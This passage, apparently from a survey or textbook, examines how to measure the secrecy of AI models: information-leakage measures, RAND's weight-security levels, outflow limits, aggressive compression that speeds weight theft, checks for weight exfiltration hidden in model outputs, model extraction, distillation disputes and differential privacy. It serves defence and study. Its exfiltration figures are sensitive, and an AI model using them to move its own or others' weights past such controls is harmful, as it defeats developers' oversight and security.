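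Some hyperproperties can be measured. A limit on mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, since a slow run is acceptable only if enough other runs are fast. So is a limit on percentage uptime over all runs. Operators routinely estimate mean response time and uptime from the runs that happen, because these are a sample of the runs that could happen.

Testing noninterference requires comparing runs that differ in the secret, but a sample of runs from a server in operation normally covers only one set of weights. The tester can load other weights and repeat the queries, which takes fairly little compute. If the secret is one training record, however, the tester has to train the model again without that record.

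### Leakage in bits

Noninterference is also too strict for most useful systems. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives the example of a password check, which has to reject wrong passwords and so reveals that the rejected guess is wrong. Similarly, a model's answers depend on its weights, so the answers nearly always reveal something about the weights. *Quantitative information flow* is the study of how much a system reveals.

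Let *X* be the secret and *Y* what the adversary observes. The adversary begins with a *prior*, a probability for each possible value of *X*. *Shannon leakage* is the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*), measured in bits. Contamination is based on the same measure, but for an untrusted input instead of a secret.

Smith regarded this as the emerging consensus but argued that it reveals little about the basic threat of an adversary guessing the whole secret in one try. He gave two short programs as examples. The secret is an 8*k*-bit number, and every value is equally likely. Program A outputs the entire secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. Program B always outputs the last *k* + 1 bits of the secret. Program A leaks about *k* + 0.169 bits and program B leaks *k* + 1, so A looks slightly safer. But one secret in eight is a multiple of 8, and A outputs all of it. The table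 shows the results for a 64-bit secret, where *k* is 8.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 3.6 × 10^16 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

*Min-entropy leakage*, in the bottom row, is Smith's alternative. He started from *vulnerability*, the chance that the adversary's best single guess is right. Before the observation, this is the probability of the likeliest value. Afterwards, it is the average over all possible observations of the probability of the value that is then the likeliest. The leakage is the number of times that vulnerability doubles:

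$$V(X) = \max_x p(x), \qquad V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y) \max_x p(x \mid y), \qquad \text{leakage} = \log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)}$$

Suppose the secret bit in Clarkson and Schneider's system is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the original version chooses each of its three options a third of the time. The output then matches the secret two times out of three, so the adversary's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The leakage is 0.42 bits measured by min-entropy and 0.08 bits measured by Shannon entropy. The policy on possible outputs allowed this leak because it didn't cover how likely each output was.

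Vulnerability, the probability that a single guess succeeds, is the closest thing here to a classical reliability measure. It is similar to the probability that a reactor's protection system fails when needed. Smith noted that an adversary with *m* guesses succeeds with a probability of at most *m* times the vulnerability.

Min-entropy leakage still leaves out differences that matter to an attacker. A third program in Smith's article always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. Its min-entropy leakage is almost exactly the same as program A's, because in both cases a single guess has about a 1 in 8 chance of being correct. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer the third program, since one of the eight must be right. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A is more useful, because the attacker knows when it has revealed the secret and can avoid guessing the rest of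 the time. Smith admitted that one number could not capture such differences, but considered the risk that a single guess is correct basic enough to build on.

Leakage per query also does not determine the total after many queries. Smith compared a password check ("is the secret equal to this number?") with a binary search ("is the secret at least this number?"). Under his definition, each question leaks 1 bit when every value of the secret is equally likely. But 20 password guesses can distinguish only 21 cases, so they leak about 4.4 bits in total, while 20 well-chosen comparisons can distinguish more than a million cases and leak 20 bits. A provider therefore could not safely estimate a model's total leakage by multiplying the leakage of one typical answer by the number of queries.

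An adversary can also choose each query based on earlier answers. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* shows how to calculate the best strategy for a limited number of queries by working backwards from the last one. However, Smith's definitions ignore computing power, so even the best strategy may be infeasible. A model's answers may contain enough information to determine its weights, even though finding those weights would take longer than any attacker can wait. Smith listed combining the information-theoretic and computational viewpoints as valuable but challenging future work.

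### What a guess is worth

Min-entropy leakage gives the adversary credit only for guessing the whole secret exactly. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a *gain function*, *g*(*w*, *x*), which is the benefit to the adversary of making guess *w* when the secret is *x*. The function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, gets part of it right or identifies one of its properties. It can also allow several tries. The adversary's expected gain from the best guess takes the place of vulnerability:

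$$V_g(X) = \max_w \sum_x p(x)\, g(w, x)$$

The leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio between the gain after the observation and the gain before it.

A thief of model weights might well accept approximate values. Suppose a weight is equally likely to have any of 256 values, and an observation reveals the top 4 of its 8 bits, leaving 16 neighbouring values. The chance of guessing the weight exactly rises from 1/256 to 1/16, so min-entropy leakage is 4 bits out of 8, which suggests that half of the secret is still safe. But if any value within 8 steps of the true one works equally well, a guess near the middle of the 16 is certain to be good enough. The thief's expected gain, which here is the chance of a good enough guess, rises from 17/256 to 1, and learning the other 4 bits would not increase it.

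Gain functions do not settle which measure to use, because someone has to choose the function. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate between supporters of Shannon entropy and min-entropy. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2024) grouped several recent measures into one family, based on the factor by which an observation multiplies the adversary's gain. This clarifies how the measures are related, but the owner still has to decide what an attacker wants.

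### The boundary of a learned secret

The secret *X* is obvious for a password, but less so for a model's weights. It could be the exact contents of the file, but then a thief who obtains the same network with two units swapped would count as having guessed wrong, although the copy works just as well. *X* could instead be the model's behaviour, but then a rival who honestly trains a similar model would come close to the secret without any disclosure. A gain function can give credit for a copy that works well enough, but there is no natural threshold for how good a copy must be to count as a breach.

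Training data pose a similar problem, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examines with a strict test. The adversary knows every training record except one and names two candidates for the remaining record. The tester chooses between them by coin toss, trains the model and gives it to the adversary, who must then work out which candidate the tester used. Training keeps its data confidential in this sense if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than guessing.

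Villa and colleagues argued that a classifier that passes this test cannot tell a cat from a dog. Suppose that relabelling one training photograph gives the adversary an advantage of at most one in a billion. Relabelling all 10,000 photographs in the training set, one at a time, then gives an advantage of at most 1 in 100,000. A model trained on correct labels would therefore be almost impossible to distinguish from one trained with every "cat" and "dog" label swapped, so it cannot have learned the difference between cats and dogs.

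The argument depends on allowing only a negligible advantage. If the test allowed an advantage of one in a thousand for each record, 10,000 changes could add up to a complete difference, and the classifier could learn. Differential privacy takes this approach by allowing each record a small influence. Usefulness therefore conflicts with near-perfect secrecy for every record, but it can be compatible with weaker secrecy.

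Villa and colleagues thought it excessive to treat every record as confidential. They suggested that a developer could handle confidential data differently during training, remove it beforehand or keep it out of the model's answers. Each option requires identifying the confidential data, which they pointed out is itself a classification problem. An automatic filter that misses 1% of a million confidential documents leaves 10,000 of them in the training data. The same secret may also appear in several records. If ten emails mention a planned merger, removing one leaves the information in the other nine.

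### What the adversary already knows

Leakage also depends on the adversary's prior beliefs. Suppose a model reveals a patient's diagnosis with certainty. The min-entropy leakage is about 10 bits for someone who considered 1,000 diagnoses equally likely, 0.15 bits for a relative who was already 90% sure of the right one, and zero for someone who had already read the diagnosis on a public web page. The model gives the same answer in all three cases, so leakage is not a property of the model alone.

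Smith assumed that everyone knows the prior. Villa and colleagues instead gave the adversary in their test every record but one, a cautious assumption that fits few real attackers. Adversaries can also hold false beliefs. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, combined the adversary's beliefs and the chance of a correct guess in a single model, but anyone using it still has to specify the beliefs.

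Leakage is especially difficult to measure in bits for weights, because the result depends on what the adversary already knows. An adversary who has the public model that a developer started from lacks only the changes that further training made. For any other adversary, the natural prior is the distribution of honestly trained weights, which is unknown for a large model. An evaluator would have to make up a prior to give any figure in bits for the leakage of such a model's weights.

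## Measuring the secrecy of model weights

An evaluator can avoid making up a prior by naming something an outsider should not have and asking how hard it is to get. For model weights, that could be the file, the exact numbers in the file, or the capability those numbers give the model. A thief who copies an unencrypted file gets all three, but other breaches expose only some of them.

| Event | File | Exact numbers | Capability |
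|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the unencrypted weight file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies an encrypted file without the key | Yes, but unreadable | No | No |
| A thief copies rounded versions of the weights | No | No | Nearly all |
| A rival trains a model on the original's answers | No | No | Some |
| An outsider uses somebody else's access to the model | No | No | Only while the access lasts |

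*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a breach of the kind in the bottom row. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using the model did not by itself give them its weights. Jonsson and Pirzadeh would call this unauthorised use a loss of exclusivity. The provider can end it by withdrawing the access, which makes it easier to end than any of the other losses.

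### A stolen encrypted file

In 1998, Donn Parker added three elements to the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability. One of them is *possession*, meaning control over the information or whatever holds it. If a thief steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN, the PIN stays confidential as long as the envelope is sealed. But the owner has lost possession and can't stop the thief from opening it.

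A thief who steals an encrypted weight file can't read the weights without the key. Trying every possible 256-bit key is infeasible, so the weights stay secret unless the thief gets the key some other way. If the developer notices the theft, it can encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy the old key. Otherwise, it will probably keep using and storing the old key, and any later leak of that key will permanently disclose the weights.

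Suppose the key has a 5% chance of leaking in any year. If the theft goes unnoticed, the weights have an 86% chance of staying secret for three years. If the developer destroys the key within a week, the chance that it leaks first is about 0.1%. A developer who counts only disclosures would record nothing on the day of the theft, while one who counts every stolen file would treat this theft like the theft of an unencrypted file. The record is more informative if it lists the loss of possession and the loss of confidentiality as separate events, each with its own date.

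Weights also have to be decrypted for use, because a model can't run on encrypted weights at a reasonable speed. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explained that the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of the chips that process queries. Some hardware restricts who can read that memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. The paper's own defence makes captured memory harder to interpret. Its stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy", and one could measure that goal in attacker effort.

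Most advice on protecting weights includes no such measurement. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls, recommends encrypting the weights, keeping them off local devices and restricting access to them. It describes each control as helping to reduce the likelihood of theft but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions of the matching attacker classes.

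| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
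| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The insiders at SL3 have less money and skill than the criminals in the same row, but they already have access. The attackers at SL4 and SL5 can also use state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

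RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures it considered the minimum. SL1 requires mostly ordinary precautions, such as multifactor authentication. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, and staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for weights in production use, storage on a completely isolated network. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet.

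RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned the measures against an attack to the lowest level at which the experts rated the attack above 1, then adjusted the lists of measures in further rounds of consultation.

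### Expert judgement instead of breach rates

The levels rank systems without measuring how far apart those systems are. From one level to the next, the attackers' budget grows by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10, then 100. Averaging levels is also meaningless. A developer with SL5 protection against hackers and SL1 protection against burglars does not have SL3 security, because a thief can choose burglary. RAND warned that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. Nobody can work out from a level how often thieves will succeed, and the Orange Book ratings that Littlewood and colleagues criticised had the same limitation.

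RAND's definitions rely on words such as "likely" and "most". An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state-backed groups. If such a system has a 90% chance of stopping each operation, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent operations will succeed. If its chance of stopping each one is 70%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 97%. RAND acknowledged that repeated attempts increase the chance of success, and it estimated that the top countries can carry out more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against one target.

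The experts' feasibility scores can't supply the missing probabilities. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some answered in words, so RAND described the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages. RAND also asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 security, so the scores are a poor guide to a developer with stronger defences. Experts were told to count an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never reached them.

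Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a different scoring method for a companion scale, which covers the know-how behind models. Their experts marked each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A score like this partly measures how many experts agree. If every expert believed that an attack would work one time in five, they might all mark it as infeasible, and the attack would get the lowest score.

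RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. Data on past operations might settle the question, but states keep that data secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

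The budgets in the table also don't measure what a theft would cost. RAND pointed out that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays much less for one more attack than it paid to develop them. When dozens of attacks use the same tools, there is no obvious way to divide the cost of the tools among the attacks.

### How organisations use the levels

Despite these weaknesses, the levels give developers and their critics a shared vocabulary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists the security of weights as an element of 11 developers' policies. Anthropic built its original policy on conditional commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help create dangerous weapons, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights.

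Anthropic has since changed how it uses the scale. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now presents some safeguards, such as SL4, as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It also dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI says Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has a section of industry recommendations.

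Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. Google may accept a lower level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other models with similar capabilities have the same level of protection. This comparison is easy to make, but it measures security only relative to other developers. If every developer used this test, all of them could pass with protection that a criminal group could defeat. Google acknowledges that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

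Outsiders have little evidence to check these judgements against. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and independent audits. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, but this is a commentator's estimate.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit with participants from AI companies and government, is turning the top level, SL5, into a standard. It wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft, adds requirements to a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Most of the added requirements are controls that an auditor could check off, such as dual authorisation for critical operations.

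The draft requires systems that use a protected model's weights to sit in an isolated part of the network, and hardware must limit how fast data can leave that part. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to be low enough to make theft of the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales", even if nobody notices the attempt. Developers set the limit themselves, based on the model's size and the attackers they expect.

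### File size, outflow and time to detection

A thief who can send data out only at a limited rate needs time, and the defenders may notice the theft before it is complete. Let *S* be the amount of data the thief has to move, *B* the permitted outflow and *D* the time until the defenders detect and stop the theft. The thief needs a time of *S*/*B* and succeeds if *D* is longer. If *D* has an exponential distribution with mean *m*, then

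$$P(\text{theft succeeds}) = P\!\left(D > \frac{S}{B}\right) = e^{-S/(Bm)}$$

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the permitted outflow is 1 megabyte per second, so moving them takes 11.6 days. If detection takes 5 days on average, the theft succeeds 10% of the time. A copy compressed to a tenth of the size takes 28 hours to move, and its theft succeeds 79% of the time.

| Size of the copy | Permitted outflow | Time needed | Success if detection takes 5 days on average | Success if it takes a year on average |
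|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 10% | 97% |
| 100 GB | 1 MB/s | 1.2 days | 79% | 99.7% |
| 1 TB | 0.01 MB/s | 1,157 days | Practically 0% | 4% |
| 100 GB | 0.01 MB/s | 116 days | Practically 0% | 73% |

The figures are invented, but the right-hand column is included because RAND reported that most intrusions by the most persistent and capable groups go undiscovered for years. Against such a group, limiting outflow to 1 megabyte per second gives almost no protection in this example, even for the uncompressed file.

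This measure improves on the levels in some ways. It has units, engineers can measure or set its parts, and a developer can see how much a change would help. If the average time to detection is 5 days and the developer wants thieves to succeed only 1% of the time, moving the weights must take 23 days. For a terabyte of weights, that limits the outflow to about 0.5 megabytes per second.

Detection time is the hardest part to estimate. If a developer staged ten thefts and took 5 days on average to notice them, the true mean could plausibly be from 2.9 to 10.4 days. The chance of stealing the full terabyte at 1 megabyte per second would then be between 2% and 33%.

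The chance of detection may not be constant either. Suppose that the monitoring misses one theft in ten and takes 5 days on average to detect the others. The chance of successfully stealing the terabyte then rises from 10% to 19%. Reducing the outflow can't bring this chance below 10% unless the theft takes so long that the thief gives up or the model loses its value. A hard limit on outflow is therefore useful even when detection fails, because at 0.01 megabytes per second an undetected thief still needs more than three years.

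### The smallest useful copy

The size of the weight file is not necessarily the amount of data a thief has to move. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much smaller a useful copy can be. Their model of a theft is almost the same as the one above. They divided the size of the compressed weights by the amount of data a thief can move in a day, which gives the number of days, *T*. If the defenders have a fixed probability *p* of detecting the theft each day, it succeeds with probability

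$$(1-p)^{T}$$

In the example, the average of 5 days is equivalent to a daily probability of 18%. Brown and colleagues assumed that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, so they counted a theft as failed if the defenders detected it before the copying finished.

Developers commonly compress models to a half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to about a sixteenth of its original size. After the repair, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge was only 1.6% lower than the original's. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

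In the terabyte example, compression by a factor of 16 raises the chance of success from 10% to 87%. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of more than 100. They based this on how closely they could reconstruct a larger model's weights, which is weaker evidence than testing the repaired model's answers.

The value of *S* depends on whether the secret is the exact weights or the model's capability. A thief with the compressed copy has nearly all of the capability, although the copy doesn't contain the exact weights and its hash would not match the original's. *S* should therefore be the size of the smallest useful copy, which nobody knows. A developer can estimate it with the best published compression method, but a better method would reduce *S*. The calculated chance of theft could then turn out to be too low, even though nothing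 about the server had changed.

### How much outflow a service needs

A public service has to send out answers, so its developer can't reduce the outflow of data to zero. In one usage pattern that Brown and colleagues considered, a person receives 5,000 words of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A million such users would receive 30 gigabytes a day. Even a thief who used the service's entire outflow would need 33 days to move a terabyte, and one who used a small part of it would need much longer. A service that also produced speech or video would have to send those users far more data, so its outflow couldn't be limited to 30 gigabytes a day.

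RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly restrict legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Perhaps some had different services in mind. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and otherwise the developer needs other controls. The limit must also apply to the combined output of all servers. If 100 servers could each send out 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte could leave in less than three hours.

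Most of the outflow consists of legitimate answers, but these could also carry hidden information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to check for this. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but a computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted server can use the same seed to check whether an answer is what the model should have produced. The match is not always perfect, because different chips round numbers differently. Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation and calculated the most information that could leave within it unnoticed.

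In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the outgoing data could carry hidden information, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. That slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Like certified robustness to poisoning, this limit doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker will try, but it does require that the attacker can't reach the checking server. It also limits only how much data leaves, so a thief who can compress the weights needs less time. If a useful copy is 16 times smaller than the file, the time needed to steal it falls from 200 days to 12.5.

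Whether 200 days is long enough depends on how quickly the model loses value. Rinberg and colleagues distinguished thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks and give defenders time to intervene, and thefts that take so long that the model may be worthless by the end. A developer that replaces its models every six months could tolerate a 200-day theft. A government worried about a model's ability to help make weapons might not, because that ability doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears.

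The outflow measure covers only data that leaves over the network, not data on a stolen drive. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to use encrypted drives for transfers that exceed the limit. The measure is also unsuitable for most training data. Unlike 1% of a model's weights, which is useless to a thief, 1% of a terabyte of medical records would expose thousands of patients' histories, and it could be copied out in less than three hours at 1 megabyte per second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that some of the know-how behind a model can leak in a brief conversation, so a limit on outflow would not protect it either.

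### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Model extraction can give people some of the capability without the file. Researchers measure how good an extracted copy is in three ways. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the copy gives the right answer. *Fidelity* is the share for which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. A copy is *functionally equivalent* if it gives the same answer as the original for every possible input. If *f* is the original, *g* the copy and *y* the right answer to input *x*, then

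$$\text{accuracy} = P[g(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = P[g(x) = f(x)]$$

and functional equivalence means that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for all *x*.

Suppose a bank's loan classifier is right 90% of the time. A copy agrees with it on 97% of applications and is right on 88%. A rival bank has trained its own classifier on its own data, without copying the first bank's. The rival's classifier is also right 90% of the time, so it is more accurate than the copy, and its errors are independent of the first bank's. The two banks' classifiers agree when both are right (81% of applications) and when both are wrong (1%), so the rival's fidelity is 82%.

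The most useful measure depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to offer a competing service cares about accuracy. A fraudster who wants to predict which applications the bank will approve needs fidelity, because the fraudster hopes to exploit the bank's mistakes. Functional equivalence is the closest to having the weights, but it is not the same, since swapping units in a layer changes the weight file without changing the answers.

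Fidelity is easy to estimate for a classifier. If a copy agrees with the original on all of 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the owner can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 0.1% of applications of that kind. This test cannot prove functional equivalence, because the two models may differ on rare inputs, such as those that contain a backdoor's trigger.

Even fidelity is hard to define for a language model, because the model may give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. If it picks at random between two equally good wordings, two of its own answers will match only half the time. An evaluator could compare the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to each word, or check whether their answers have the same meaning, but the two methods give the same copy different scores.

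### Query cost as attacker effort

When an attack consists of queries, the provider can easily measure part of the attacker's effort by counting them, because they all pass through its servers. The attack costs at least the number of queries times the price per query. The provider can raise this cost by increasing the price or by limiting the number of queries per account, a measure included in RAND's SL3 benchmark. But an attacker with many accounts may look like many ordinary customers, so the provider can know the total number of queries without knowing how many belong to one attack.

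The effort required also depends on what the attacker wants to copy. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains up to 1.1 trillion bits. If its vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, a 500-token answer can carry at most about 8,800 bits. If the weights can't be compressed, an attacker who sees only the text needs at least 127 million such answers to recover them exactly, and working out the weights from those answers may also be infeasible. An attacker who only wants a copy that works well needs much less information, and a rival who already has a good model needs less still.

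Researchers have recovered exact weights in more limited cases. Brown and colleagues mention a 2016 attack in which Tramèr and colleagues recovered all the weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple kind of model. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a model from its answers. In a hypothetical language model with 70 billion weights, a final layer that converts 8,000 internal values into scores for 100,000 tokens would contain 800 million weights, or just over 1% of the total.

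Recovering a model's final layer is a breach of confidentiality if secrecy is measured by exact numbers, since the attacker has weights that the developer meant to keep secret. But the attacker has gained very little capability, because they can't use the final layer to answer questions without the layers before it. The share of weights recovered is therefore a poor measure of how much capability has leaked.

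A better measure would be the number of queries needed to reach a given fidelity, but it needs a baseline. Suppose a rival bank starts with the classifier described above, which agrees with the original on 82% of applications. The bank raises agreement to 90% after 100,000 queries and to 95% after a million. The queries account only for the rise above 82%, so a provider who sees 95% agreement can't tell how much of it came from queries without knowing how good the rival's classifier was before.

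The number of queries the best known method needs is also only an upper limit on the number an attacker needs. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain about how feasible such attacks are, now and in the future, whereas for most other kinds of attack they had past cases to judge from.

### Disputes over distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious, and providers' terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. RAND included distillation in its list of ways to steal weights, although a rival that distills a model never obtains its weights. Brown and colleagues noted that models distilled through queries typically perform much worse than the original. But a rival doesn't have to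 rely on distillation alone, since it can combine the answers with other training data.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied training their reasoning model on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that their web data could include text written by AI. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts for large-scale distillation.

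A provider can support such an accusation with the number of accounts and exchanges involved, but these figures measure the attacker's effort, not how much the attacker learned. Suppose a provider traces 10 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each to a rival. Those 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of a training set of 15 trillion. The rival could argue that so small a share made no difference, and the provider could reply that answers to well-chosen questions are far more useful for training than ordinary web text. The poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues showed that a tiny share of the training data can change a model's behaviour. Only the rival could settle the matter, by retraining the model without those answers, and it has no reason to pay for that.

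High similarity between two models doesn't prove that one was copied from the other. If two binary classifiers are each right 90% of the time, they must agree on at least 80% of inputs. If each is right 99% of the time, they must agree on at least 98%. A fidelity (rate of agreement) of 95% would therefore be suspicious for the first pair, but the second pair would exceed it even if the models were developed independently. A fixed threshold would lead to more false accusations of copying as models improved. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, and some tests of whether one model derives from another use this. But models trained independently on the same faulty web pages can also make the same mistakes.

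One could instead measure how much money copying saved the rival. Suppose a rival would have spent $100 million to reach a certain accuracy on its own, but spent $60 million with the help of another model's answers. The $40 million saving is a plausible measure of what leaked, and it would put a stolen file and a distilled model on the same scale. However, nobody can observe what the rival would have spent otherwise. People would also have to agree on how large a saving amounts to theft, because some savings are legal, such as those from reading a competitor's published research.

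The terms of use prohibit training on the model's answers, whether or not the resulting model resembles the original, so they need no similarity threshold. A breach is therefore a definite event, like an unauthorised read of a weight file. But it happens on the rival's computers, so the provider has no log of it.

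## Measuring how much a model reveals of its training data

Encryption and access controls can protect a stored dataset, but developers deliberately release the models trained on it or let outsiders query them. The weights depend on the training data, so an outsider may learn something about the data without access to the dataset. A hospital could keep its patients' records on an isolated server and still publish a model that outputs parts of them. Villa and colleagues suggested that only people authorised to see the private data should be able to use a model fine-tuned on it. That might work inside one hospital, but not for a developer who wants to sell access to the public.

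Such a developer can limit what each record contributes during training, or attack the finished model and see what comes out.

### A limit on the influence of one record

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee, set by the parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), that limits how much one record can change what training produces. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let *M* be a training procedure that uses random numbers, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

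$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If both parameters are zero, no record has any effect and the model learns nothing. A larger ε allows a single record to shift the probabilities further.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one patient's record was in the training data. *D* contains the record and *D′* does not. Whatever method the attacker uses, it gives the verdict "yes" for some models and "no" for the rest. Let *S* be the set of models that get a "yes". The probability on the left is then the *true-positive rate* (TPR), the chance of a "yes" when the record was there. The probability on the right is the *false-positive rate* (FPR), the chance of a "yes" when it wasn't. Therefore

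$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying the definition to the "no" verdicts, with the two datasets swapped, gives another limit: TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR − δ). The lower of the two limits applies. The table shows the results when δ is negligible. The last column is for an attacker who starts with even odds that the record was in the data.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 10% | Highest share of correct verdicts |
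|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 74% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Whether an ε of 2 is good protection depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wrongly flags at most one in a thousand non-members will identify fewer than 1 in 100 members. One who wants the highest overall accuracy could be right in up to 88% of cases, which is a min-entropy leakage of 0.82 bits out of 1. With an ε of 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, though real attackers may be far less accurate than it allows.

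Like certified robustness to poisoning, the limit holds against any attacker, even one who knows every other record. It also holds after any later processing that doesn't use the training data again, so it still applies if a thief compresses the weights or a customer collects a million answers.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes how developers usually achieve the guarantee. At each training step, the software calculates how each record would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size (*clipping*), and adds random noise to the total. Clipping is necessary because calculating the largest effect one record could have is computationally infeasible in general. The method assumes an attacker who has the weights. Many deployed models expose only their answers, so the limit may greatly overstate what an attacker can learn from them.

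### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights and, at the time, the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the protected unit.

Training took 100,000 steps, each on a random batch of about 518,000 sequences. If clipping limits one sequence's effect on the weights to 1 unit, the noise in any given direction had a standard deviation of about 0.61 units. A pattern present in the whole batch could change the weights by up to 518,000 units, so the noise obscured common patterns much less than the details of one sequence. The dataset of 13 trillion tokens makes about 12.7 billion sequences, and each was used in only about four steps on average. An attacker doesn't know which steps used a given sequence,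 which adds to the protection.

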